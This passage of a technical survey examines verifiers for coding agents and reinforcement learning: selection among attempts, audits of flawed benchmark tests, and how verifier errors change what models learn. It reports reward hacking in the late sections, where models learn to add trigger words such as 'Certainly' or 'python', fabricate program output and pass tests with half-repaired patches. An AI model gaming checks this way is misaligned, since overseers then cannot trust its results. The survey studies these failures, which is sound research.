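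Jain and colleagues also have some evidence on the effect of a better verifier. Going from 16 attempts to 21 raised Best@k from 47.6% to 48.4%. Keeping 16 attempts and running the test writer five more times raised it to 49.3%, and a run of the test writer usually takes much less compute than another attempt at the fix.

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), an agent trained by reinforcement learning in the R2E-Gym environments, uses the same approach. It solved 42.2% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt and 57.9% when choosing among 8. Choosing among 16 raised this only to 59.0%, although coverage with 16 attempts was 71.0%.

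*LatentSift* (Han, Jin et al., 2026) examined where this process loses correct patches. The learned scorer first discards half of the attempts, existing tests and then generated tests remove more, and the scorer chooses among the survivors. These steps can use more tokens than producing the attempts. When DeepSWE's 16 attempts included a correct patch, at least one survived the first cut 97.4% of the time, compared with 93.2% if half were discarded at random. Most of the losses must therefore come later, when the system chooses among a few plausible patches. Han and colleagues replaced the first cut with a filter based on the agent's own internal activations, which saved many tokens but raised the final score only from 59.3% to 60.1%.

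### Combining weak verifiers

If no single verifier is good enough, developers can combine many. The simplest way is to average their scores, but bad verifiers can then outweigh good ones. Saad-Falcon and colleagues sampled 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B on four benchmarks of mathematics and academic questions. The model's first answer was right 68.4% of the time on average. Choosing answers by the average score of ten highly ranked reward models raised this to only 69.1%, while a majority vote reached 72.2%.

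Their method, Weaver, gives better verifiers more weight. It draws on 33 reward models and model judges, turns their scores into yes-or-no votes, and drops the least useful ones. It then estimates the error rates of the rest, mostly without labelled answers. This is possible because verifiers that track the truth agree with each other more often than chance would predict. If they make their errors independently, then for verifiers A and B,

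P(both accept) = p × TPR_A × TPR_B + (1 − p) × FPR_A × FPR_B

where p is the share of answers that are right, which Weaver estimates from labels for about 1% of the questions. With enough verifiers there are enough of these equations to solve for all the error rates. Weaver then applies Bayes' rule. An acceptance by a verifier with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 4, while one with rates of 0.6 and 0.5 multiplies them by only 1.2.

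Weaver chose a correct answer 87.7% of the time, with coverage at 91.9%. On MATH500, a subset of MATH, it chose correctly 93.4% of the time, with coverage at 98.6%, so the plateau that Brown and colleagues saw was not a permanent limit.

The method may work less well on code. The main results include no programming tasks. Language models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, which violates the method's independence assumption. The gains also shrank as the researchers added more verifiers. One refinement sorts questions by the share of answers that are correct, which a user wouldn't normally know.

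### How much of the gap is closed in 2026

A useful measure is the share of the possible gain that a selector recovers:

share recovered = (Best@k − pass@1) / (pass@k − pass@1)

This measure is 0% for picking at random and 100% for a perfect selector. Four papers from 2026 give the numbers needed to calculate it for software agents.

In January, *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) scored patches against a checklist written for each issue. With attempts from Qwen3-Coder-30B, this method picked a correct patch for 54.2% of issues, compared with 49.0% for generated tests. In May, *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) used model critics to discard patches and then a model to compare the rest in pairs. In July, *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) also compared attempts in pairs, but used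 the probabilities a model gives to each of 20 possible scores instead of only the most likely score. This avoids ties, which affected 27% of comparisons with an ordinary model judge. In August, *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) reported results for an agent that runs eight times and keeps the tests from each run along with the patch.

All but the last row below are for SWE-bench Verified. The last is for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. Scores are in percent and gaps in percentage points.

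| Source and generator | k | pass@1 | Best@k | pass@k | Selection gap | Share recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jain and colleagues, R2E-Gym-32B | 26 | 34.4 | 51.0 | 64.4 | 13.4 | 55% |
| Together AI, DeepSWE | 16 | 42.2 | 59.0 | 71.0 | 12.0 | 58% |
| *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Qwen3-32B | 16 | 22.6 | 40.6 | 51.4 | 10.8 | 63% |
| *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 16 | 39.6 | 54.2 | 65.6 | 11.4 | 56% |
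| Sunkaraneni and colleagues, GPT-5.4 nano | 8 | 67.0 | 76.4 | 79.0 | 2.6 | 78% |
| Kwok and colleagues, one attempt each from three models | 3 | 76.1 | 78.2 | 84.4 | 6.2 | 25% |
| *Kozuchi Agent*, eight runs of one model | 8 | 67.7 | 74.8 | 81.6 | 6.8 | 51% |
| Kwok and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | 5 | 83.1 | 86.5 | 92.1 | 5.6 | 38% |

The selection gap is smaller for the stronger generators, at 3 to 7 points compared with 11 to 13 for the weaker ones. This is mostly because stronger models leave less to gain, though those experiments also used fewer attempts. The share of the possible gain that selectors recover has no clear upward trend. The best figure, 78%, is somewhat uncertain because its 67.0% baseline comes from a separate single run rather than the average of the eight attempts. Since the benchmark's tests define what counts as right, some of the "right" patches that selectors passed over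 may also have been bad patches that the tests failed to catch.

*Kozuchi Agent* made eight attempts at each of 500 issues. Every attempt succeeded on 234 issues and every attempt failed on 92, so the selector's choice mattered for only the other 174. Picking at random would have solved about 60% of those, and the selector solved 80%. Overall, the selector did about as well with eight attempts per issue as a perfect selector would have done with two.

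More information can improve selectors. For one fixed set of attempts by Qwen3.6-27B, Sunkaraneni and colleagues found that the model comparing patches chose the correct one only 54% of the time, and the system recovered 24% of the possible gain. Showing the model more of the project raised these figures to 59% and 40%.

They also prove that repeating each comparison lets a selector choose reliably even if it only slightly favors right attempts, as long as the repeats are independent and it favors the right attempt in every pair. The second condition fails in practice. On Terminal-Bench, the verifier that Kwok and colleagues used ranked a right attempt above a wrong one 74.7% of the time. If that were the chance of success on every pair, a majority of 15 independent votes would be right about 98% of the time. But averaging 16 repeats raised the accuracy only to 77.5%, which means that on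 many pairs the verifier consistently ranks the wrong attempt higher, and repeating the comparison doesn't help.

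## How tests are built and how often they are wrong

Developers get most test-based tasks for coding agents from changes that open-source projects have already made. On GitHub, a contributor submits a change as a pull request, and the project's maintainers review it and decide whether to merge it. A pull request that fixes a bug often includes tests for the fix, so it provides both a task and a way to grade solutions. But the contributor wrote those tests for one particular fix and had no reason to consider whether they would give the right result for a different one.

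### From a merged change to a task

The Qwen Team describes its procedure in *The Verification Horizon*:

1. Find a merged pull request that links to an issue. The issue supplies the instruction.
2. Split the change into a fix patch, which alters the program, and a test patch, which alters its tests.
3. Restore the project to its state before the fix, and delete the later history, where an agent could look up the answer.
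4. Build a container, which packages the project with the software it needs to run, and write a script that runs the tests and returns pass or fail.
5. Run the script twice. It must fail on the old code with the test patch added, and pass once the fix patch is there too. If it doesn't, an agent repairs the script and tries again.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that SWE-bench, the larger benchmark from which SWE-bench Verified comes, uses two kinds of test. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass after the maintainers' fix, so they check that the bug is gone. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix, so they check that the agent's patch hasn't broken something that used to work. The patch must pass both kinds, and the agent sees neither.

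The before-and-after check catches broken set-ups and tests unrelated to the change. However, it runs the tests on only two programs, the broken one and the maintainers' fix. An agent will usually write a third program, which the tests may wrongly reject, or wrongly accept as in the DeepChem example.

The check also does not use the instruction, so a task can pass even when the issue is only a few words long, refers to a private Slack conversation, or describes a different problem from the one the tests cover. The Qwen Team gives examples of all three, and of tests that require the output to include the maintainers' typos.

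### Correct fixes that fail

In 2024, OpenAI hired 93 developers to review 1,699 of SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks, and three developers labelled each task. One task came from a user of scikit-learn, a machine learning library, who noticed that an option called `copy` had no effect and asked whether they had missed something. The maintainers decided to retire the option, and their test requires a deprecation warning in the exact words they agreed on while discussing the pull request. An agent that sees only the user's question has almost no chance of producing that wording.

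The reviewers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid fixes and 38.3% for vague descriptions. OpenAI dropped a task if any of its three reviewers considered it seriously flawed, which removed 68.3% of the tasks. This rule was deliberately strict, so the percentages probably overstate how common the flaws were. OpenAI then selected 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified. The best score with GPT-4o roughly doubled, from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the review removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

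Many flaws survived. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious problems in 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and enforced details of the maintainers' code. One issue asked a diagram tool in the Pylint project to read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name crashes before any test runs.
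- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and covered behaviour missing from the description. One pull request to SymPy, an algebra library, fixed three separate issues with the same function. The task describes only one of them but tests all three.
- The other 5.1% had assorted problems.

OpenAI chose the 138 tasks, which are 27.6% of the benchmark, because a model often failed them. Unfair tests cause failures, so they are bound to be more common in this sample than in the whole benchmark. The 59.4% comes to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of all 500. That is a minimum for the whole benchmark, because the audit left out the other 362 tasks, but it is still higher than the 5–10% error rate that the research group Epoch AI estimated earlier in its guide to the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*. The audit also had little chance of finding tests that are too easy to pass, since most tasks with such tests would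 be among those o3 solved.

Narrow tests make memorisation a bigger problem. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't ask for. The model's reasoning included a recollection that Django, the web framework, had added this parameter around version 4.1. A model that had never seen the real fix could have written equally good code and failed the tests.

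### Wrong fixes that pass

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, looked for the opposite error, in which an incorrect patch passes the tests. They ran more thorough tests on the 877 patches with which three coding agents had passed SWE-bench Verified tasks.

The researchers first ran each project's whole test suite. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch can break another part of the project and still pass. Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed a test elsewhere in the project that the human fix passed. This count excludes flaky tests and tests of coding conventions such as trailing spaces.

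The researchers then built a tool called PatchDiff to search for errors that the whole suite would miss. It gives a language model the human fix, the agent's patch and a function that the patches affect, and prompts it to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. It then runs each test 20 times with each patch and discards the flaky ones. PatchDiff found behavioural differences in 29.6% of the accepted patches. They also tried all three tools on 133 patches, where two existing test generators, which write general tests for a file without comparing patches, found no differences.

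One of these patches was for a SymPy bug in which creating an ordinary point with automatic evaluation turned off raised an error about imaginary coordinates. The maintainers corrected the faulty check. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which removed the error but also let users create points with imaginary coordinates. The patch passed SWE-bench's tests. PatchDiff's test attempted to create such a point, and only the maintainers' version rejected it.

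A patch can behave differently from the human fix and still be correct. The researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 right, but couldn't decide about the other 51. Half of the 22 did what the issue asked but broke something else. From this sample and the results of the full test suites, they estimate that about 11% of all accepted patches are wrong, which would inflate the agents' scores by about 6 percentage points. If all the undecided patches were wrong, the share of wrong patches would be around 30%.

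PatchDiff needs the human fix for comparison, so it can't help an agent with a new bug. It can strengthen the tests for tasks with a known fix, including every training task built from a merged pull request.

### Two audits of SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with longer tasks from a wider range of projects. Within five months, two companies had published audits of it.

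Datacurve reports that Pro's tests gave 8% false positives and 25% false negatives. VentureBeat, a technology news site, gives 8.5% and 24% in its account of the May 2026 audit. It says Datacurve picked 30 tasks at random, had ten model configurations attempt each one three times, and used a language model to judge whether each patch solved the problem. The judge's own errors could affect these figures. Datacurve also had an interest in the result, because it was launching a rival benchmark called DeepSWE (not the Together AI agent of the same name), for which it measured error rates of 0.3% and 1.1%.

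VentureBeat describes the two figures as the share of wrong patches accepted and the share of right patches rejected, which would mean an FPR of 8.5% and a TPR of 76%. If p is the share of attempts that are right, then the score that the benchmark reports is

measured score = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR = FPR + J × p

where J is Youden's J, here 0.675. Two models that are right 50% and 60% of the time would score about 42% and 49%, so a true difference of ten points would shrink to less than seven. A model that was always right would score 76%. But frontier models have reached 80.3% on Pro's public tasks, so these error rates can't apply equally to every model. The best models may be better at guessing or remembering the details that the tests require. It is also possible that 30 tasks were too few to represent the benchmark.

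OpenAI published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, in July 2026. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken, and OpenAI reviewed those 286 in two ways. In the first, software agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, which gave 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of all 731. In the second, five engineers separately reviewed each task, which gave 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. Any broken tasks that the filter missed would add to these counts. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

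Besides tests that were too strict and prompts that left out requirements, OpenAI found prompts that pointed towards the wrong behaviour and tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers and the agents disagreed most about these weak tests, which the engineers chose as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents for 4.1%.

If 30% of the tasks are broken and the best models pass 80.3% of all tasks, they must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have weak tests, which can let incorrect solutions through, but there seem to be too few of these to account for all the passes. On the other broken tasks, a pass may mean that the model guessed or remembered an unstated requirement.

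### Screening tasks with a model

Engineers can't review every task in a large training set as carefully as OpenAI reviewed these benchmarks. The Qwen Team therefore built an agent to screen its training tasks. For each task, the agent explores the project, runs commands, and reads the tests, then judges whether the instruction is clear enough to work from and whether the tests check what the instruction requires.

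*The Verification Horizon* compares the agent's answers with human labels. Precision is the share of the agent's positive answers that are correct, and recall is another name for the TPR. These are the results in percent for three versions of the agent, all of which take a majority vote of three runs:

| Information given to the agent | Clear instruction: precision / recall | Tests match instruction: precision / recall |
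| --- | --- | --- |
| Task only | 95.5 / 92.2 | 73.5 / 76.6 |
| Task and worked examples | 100 / 85.7 | 78.7 / 78.7 |
| Task, worked examples and human fix | 100 / 83.1 | 75.9 / 87.2 |

The second question is much harder, because the agent has to work out from the source code which behaviour the tests cover. If "positive" means a good match, as the label's name suggests, about a quarter of the tasks that the agent approves on this question have tests that don't match the instruction, even though the agent can see the human fix. Screening reduces the number of mismatched tasks in the training data but still leaves many of them.

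The team also sorted tasks by how often one of its models solved them. Tasks that the model never solved were much more likely to be badly specified. Developers often drop tasks their model never solves, as Golubev and colleagues did, but this also removes fair tasks that are merely too hard for the current model. Screening for quality could let developers keep the fair tasks for later, when a stronger model might solve them.

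Reinforcement learning on the screened tasks gave better results than training without the screen on SWE-Bench Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench, and about the same results on SWE-bench Verified. The team published training curves but did not state the size of the gains. The improvement on Pro is slightly weaker evidence, because a model can gain points there by meeting unstated requirements.

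### Patches that pass but that maintainers would reject

So far, a "right" patch has meant one that fixes the bug and breaks nothing. Maintainers ask for more before they merge a change, including readable code that follows the project's conventions.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, first compared the two standards on a small scale in its *Research Update* (2025), which used 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). When METR staff reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests, none was ready to merge. Even code that worked often had formatting errors, too few tests or other quality problems.

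In a later, larger study, METR (2026) had four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 tasks. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and approved only 68% of them, although the projects had merged all 47.

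METR divided each model's merge rate by that 68% to account for how much maintainers' decisions vary. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 50%. The adjusted rates were on average 24 points below the models' benchmark scores, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

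Some rejections were for style, but others were because the patch broke other code or didn't solve the problem. METR also found that, across successive models, merge rates rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores. But this result depends on including GPT-5, the only model in the study that hadn't led the benchmark on release. Without it, the difference falls to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12.

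Several features of the study affect how far its results apply. The models had one try and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review. METR expects better prompting would fix many of the problems. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks their projects normally run. On the other hand, METR told them not to mark patches down for missing tests, which helped the models. The newest model in the study is more than a year old.

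A METR study seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, which found far more tests that reject correct code. METR had maintainers review patches that failed the benchmark's tests for 27 issues, and they would have merged a rejected patch for only one of those issues. With so few issues, chance could explain part of the difference. The standards also differed, since OpenAI's engineers judged whether the tests could reject working code, while METR's maintainers judged whether they would merge a specific patch. A patch could work, fail an unfair test, and still be too untidy to merge.

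Tests can cover some of what reviewers ask for. In *SWE-Gate*, Li (2026) built 303 repair tasks around requirements from real code-review comments, with functional tests for the repair and separate tests for the requirement. Agents using four models produced 644 repairs that passed the functional tests, and 221 of those (34%) broke the reviewer's requirement. Since Li designed the tasks around such requirements, the rate on ordinary bug reports could well differ.

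Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has tried to build the maintainers' standards into a benchmark. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe 150 tasks written by maintainers of 36 open-source projects, who spent more than 40 hours on each. The grading combines ordinary tests with other checks:

- The agent has to write tests of its own, and these must fail on the old code.
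- A language model adjusts the reference tests to fit the agent's choice of names and wording, so that a correct solution doesn't fail for calling a function something else.
- A scope check limits which files the agent may change and how many lines.
- A language model reviews the code against written criteria for style and design.

Maintainers decide which criteria are blockers, which a change must meet for them to merge it. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Other solutions get a weighted share of the available points. Before a task goes into the benchmark, its author tries to get a bad solution past the grader and to find a good solution that the grader rejects.

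One task asks for a C++ program to print all its warnings through a single function, `LOG_WARNING`. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 kept sending the first line through the new function and the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text, so a test of the program's output can't detect the problem. If somebody later changes where warnings go, only the first line will go to the new destination. The maintainer required this to be fixed before the change could be merged.

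Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version in October, with stricter criteria and larger tasks. The reference solutions change 89% more lines on average than in version 1.1. These are the scores that Cognition published for both versions, in percent:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 |
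| SWE-2 | 50.0 | 23.9 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 28.6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 26.3 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0 | 24.3 |

The six models scored within 8 points of each other on the old version and are spread over 22 points on the new one. The tasks grew at the same time as the standards rose, so it is unclear how much of the drop in scores comes from code quality. The scores also understate how often a model's work clears every blocker, since a solution can do that and still lose points on the other criteria. At least 45.5% of Claude Opus 5.5's solutions clear every blocker.

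Cognition's evidence that its grading is more accurate is harder to assess. In the launch post for the first version, the company claims an 81% reduction compared with SWE-Bench Pro, but describes it as a reduction in false positives in one place and in all grading errors in another. Cognition also keeps the tasks private to keep them out of training data, which prevents outsiders from auditing them as they audited Verified and Pro. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish an audit trail, including audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. Cognition could publish much of this without releasing the tasks.

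## How wrong verdicts change what a model learns

Two of the eight attempts at the DeepChem bug are right. With correct verdicts, each right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If the test accepts one of the wrong patches because it fixes only the data and label arrays, three attempts have a reward of 1, the mean rises to 0.375, and the standard deviation becomes √(0.375 × 0.625), or about 0.484. Each accepted attempt then has an advantage of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484, or +1.29, and each rejected one −0.77. The last column shows the opposite error, in which the test rejects one of the two right patches.

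| Attempt | Correct verdicts | One wrong patch accepted | One right patch rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right and accepted | +1.73 | +1.29 | +2.65 |
| Misjudged | – | +1.29 instead of −0.58 | −0.38 instead of +1.73 |
| Wrong and rejected | −0.58 | −0.77 | −0.38 |

After the false positive, the update reinforces the half-repaired patch exactly as strongly as each correct one. The error is worse on a task that the model can't do yet. If all eight attempts are wrong and the test accepts one of them, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. With correct verdicts, the model would have learned nothing from the group.

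### When errors slow learning and when they reverse it

Rad and colleagues worked out what such errors do on average. Let p again be the share of attempts that are right. The derivation takes four steps:

1. The verifier accepts a share q of all attempts, where q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR.
2. Pass/fail rewards with mean q have a standard deviation σ = √(q(1 − q)). An accepted attempt therefore has an advantage of (1 − q)/σ, and a rejected one has −q/σ.
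3. The verifier accepts a right attempt with probability TPR, so the average advantage of a right attempt is [TPR × (1 − q) − (1 − TPR) × q]/σ, which simplifies to (TPR − q)/σ. For a wrong attempt it is (FPR − q)/σ.
4. Subtracting one from the other leaves (TPR − FPR)/σ, or J/σ.

The group with the false positive fits this formula. The test accepted both right attempts and one of the six wrong ones, so J is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83, and J/σ is 1.72. This matches the difference between the right attempts' average of +1.29 and the wrong attempts' average of −0.43. With correct verdicts, the difference was 2.31.

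To see what this does over many updates, take a single task and a model with one adjustable number z, which sets the probability of a right attempt through p = 1/(1 + e^−z). An average update raises z by η × p(1 − p) × J/σ, where η is the step size. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. So:

average change in p per update = η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether p rises or falls. If J is above zero, wrong attempts become rarer until they disappear. If J is zero, p stays the same on average. If J is below zero, wrong attempts become more common until they replace the right ones. The formula also gives no change when p is zero, because there are no right attempts to reinforce.

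According to Rad and colleagues, a model trained with a verifier whose J is 0.5 needs roughly twice as many updates as one trained with a perfect verifier, but it reaches the same result.

They tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems. They took the verdicts of the problems' own tests as the truth and flipped some of them at random. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 updates. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training, and these are the results afterwards:

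| J | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Problems solved | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The model improved when J was positive, barely changed when J was zero, and lost nearly all its ability when J was slightly negative. The formula predicts a much slower drop for a J so close to zero. The researchers suspect that failing models wrote longer answers, which the system cut off and scored as failures, so the true J was probably lower.

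The two settings with a J of 0.3 differ because σ differs. For a model that is right 12.8% of the time, J/σ is about 1.6 if all the errors are false negatives and about 0.7 if they are all false positives. Once the model is right more than half the time, J/σ is higher with false positives. So false positives hurt more on hard tasks and false negatives hurt more on easy ones, at least when errors are random.

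The experiment supports the "rate" half of the slogan better than the "fate" half, since every noisy run was still behind when training stopped. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether extra computation closes the gap, using two smaller Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, and found that the gap mostly persisted. But the extra computation went into more attempts per problem, which in the formula above makes each update less noisy but no larger on average, so the test doesn't settle whether much longer training would close the gap. False negatives did more harm than false positives in that study, possibly because GSM8K is easy enough for the models to be right more than half the time.

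### Errors that depend on what the model writes

The derivation assumes that the verifier's errors don't depend on what the model does. Every wrong attempt must have the same chance of being accepted, so that the TPR and FPR stay fixed as the model changes. A test suite breaks this assumption because, unless it is flaky, it always gives the same patch the same verdict.

In a hypothetical set of 100 attempts at the DeepChem bug, five are right, ten are half-repaired patches that the test always accepts, and 85 are other failures that it always rejects. The FPR is 10/95, or about 11%, and J is 0.89. Training then eliminates the 85 rejected failures. The test accepts all the wrong attempts that remain, so the FPR rises to 100% and J falls to zero, even though the test hasn't changed. Rad and colleagues' equations also imply that when kinds of solution earn equal rewards, the one that is most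 common at the start gradually replaces the others, so in this example the half-repaired patches would replace the correct ones.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied errors of this kind, which they call systematic. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, to add and subtract decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A computer can check such sums exactly, so the researchers could plant an error in the verifier used for training and still track the model's true accuracy. Training ran for 500 steps. These are the shares of new sums that each model then got right on one attempt, in percent:

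| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo 3 7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula symbol | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
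| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The researchers say that random errors and systematic false negatives only delay learning. This is clearly right for the formula symbol, which the models learned to avoid before catching up. It fits less well when half of OLMo's right answers were rejected at random, because the model was still 13 points behind at the end.

In a more extreme test, the verifier rejected every right answer written in English, which at first was nearly all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both models then improved at the sums, though after a longer delay. False negatives can therefore greatly change how a model writes its answers without stopping it from learning the task.

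Systematic false positives had more lasting effects. When the verifier accepted answers within a set distance of the true value, the models learned to get close, and the false positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. From then on, almost every attempt passed and exact answers earned no extra reward, so the advantages in most groups were zero and learning plateaued.

### Why "Certainly" and "python" had different effects

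Both words guarantee a reward, so a model could earn it by adding either one to its usual answer. The models did roughly this with "Certainly!", opening with the word and then working through the sum as before, mostly correctly. Once every answer contained the word, every answer passed and accuracy stopped rising.

With "python", the models learned to add the word and also to write a short Python program and show its output, a pattern that accompanies the word in their training data. They had no way to run the program, so they made up the output. In one example, the model reported −33.054 when the true answer was 79.637. Training rewarded this pattern over doing the arithmetic, and accuracy collapsed.

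Egashira and colleagues measure the difference with what they call conditional advantage. They score a set of attempts with the perfect verifier, compute each attempt's advantage, and average the advantages of the attempts that contain the trigger. The result is positive if those attempts are right more often than the others. They then trained OLMo about sixty times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of the runs show the pattern:

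| Trigger phrase | Share of answers containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases associated with right answers spread and led to a plateau. A phrase associated with wrong answers caused a collapse if it was common at the start. OLMo, for example, learned to repeat the words of the prompt ("reason step by step") instead of solving the problem. If such a phrase was rare at the start, the model got more reward from answering correctly than from using the phrase, and the phrase disappeared.

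This is why the initial error rate is a poor guide to final accuracy. "Add the first" and "let me verify" started at about the same frequency, but one run ended 17 points above the other. A verifier that accepted half of all wrong answers at random did far less damage than either "Certainly" or "python". The researchers also made the verifier that accepted near misses stricter, so that it accepted them on only one side of the true value. It accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but final accuracy was lower, especially for OLMo. When the verifier allows errors on both sides, aiming at the true value is still a good strategy, but a one-sided allowance probably teaches the model to aim too high or too low.

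The outcome also depends on the model. The "python" error had no effect on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a chat model that never used the word during training and so never received the reward. Checking a verifier on one model's attempts may therefore tell a developer little about how the verifier will affect another model.

When the researchers used the perfect verifier on one step in ten, the stalled runs mostly recovered, though the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. Preventing the "python" collapse required using the perfect verifier on every second step. When the verifier accepted "python" answers only half the time, the models stopped exploiting the error and training was close to normal.

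These experiments planted simple errors, mostly one at a time, in a task where a true verifier exists. The results show that a verifier with a low error rate can ruin a training run, but not how often real verifiers have errors that a model can learn to trigger.

### How much random error training can absorb

Researchers disagree even about the effect of random errors. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) report the most optimistic result in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics and reversed the rewards for a random 40% of questions. Its accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. Training collapsed when they reversed the rewards for 50% of questions.

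Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reach the opposite conclusion. They re-examined an experiment by Shao and colleagues in which a model seemed to learn almost as well from entirely wrong answer keys as from right ones, and found that at least 16% of the "wrong" keys were right. With those removed, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 when trained on wrong keys than when trained on right ones. Training on wrong keys worked about as well as rewarding the model for putting any answer in a box.

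The two papers' results differ less than their titles suggest. Lv and colleagues measured a loss of almost 4 points with 40% of rewards reversed, and Zhu and Kang measured a loss of a little over 3 points on the same benchmark with 50% of answer keys wrong. Lv and colleagues call training robust because they compare the loss with a gain of 67 points, while Zhu and Kang compare their result with what clean data would have given.

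Much of that 67-point gain also depended little on correct verdicts. When Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded only phrases such as "First, I need to", the model still peaked at 70.2%. It peaked 5.6 points higher with correct rewards, but only 1.8 points higher when 40% of the rewards were reversed. The noise therefore removed about two-thirds of the gain that came from checking answers. This comparison is rough because it uses each run's best score.

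The kind of error also matters. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for all attempts at a question together. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, explain why this is fairly mild. Reversing every reward in a group reverses every advantage, so if groups are reversed with probability r, the average advantage is (1 − 2r) times the correct one. At 40%, a fifth of the correct average advantage remains, and at 50% none does, which fits the collapse.

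The code experiment used short Python exercises with three tests each. For Qwen3 8B, average scores were within 1 point of clean training with up to 20% of groups reversed, and about 2 points lower with 30% reversed. Scores dropped substantially when 40% or more were reversed. These estimates have wide uncertainty, and the data at 20% are compatible with a loss of almost 3 points.

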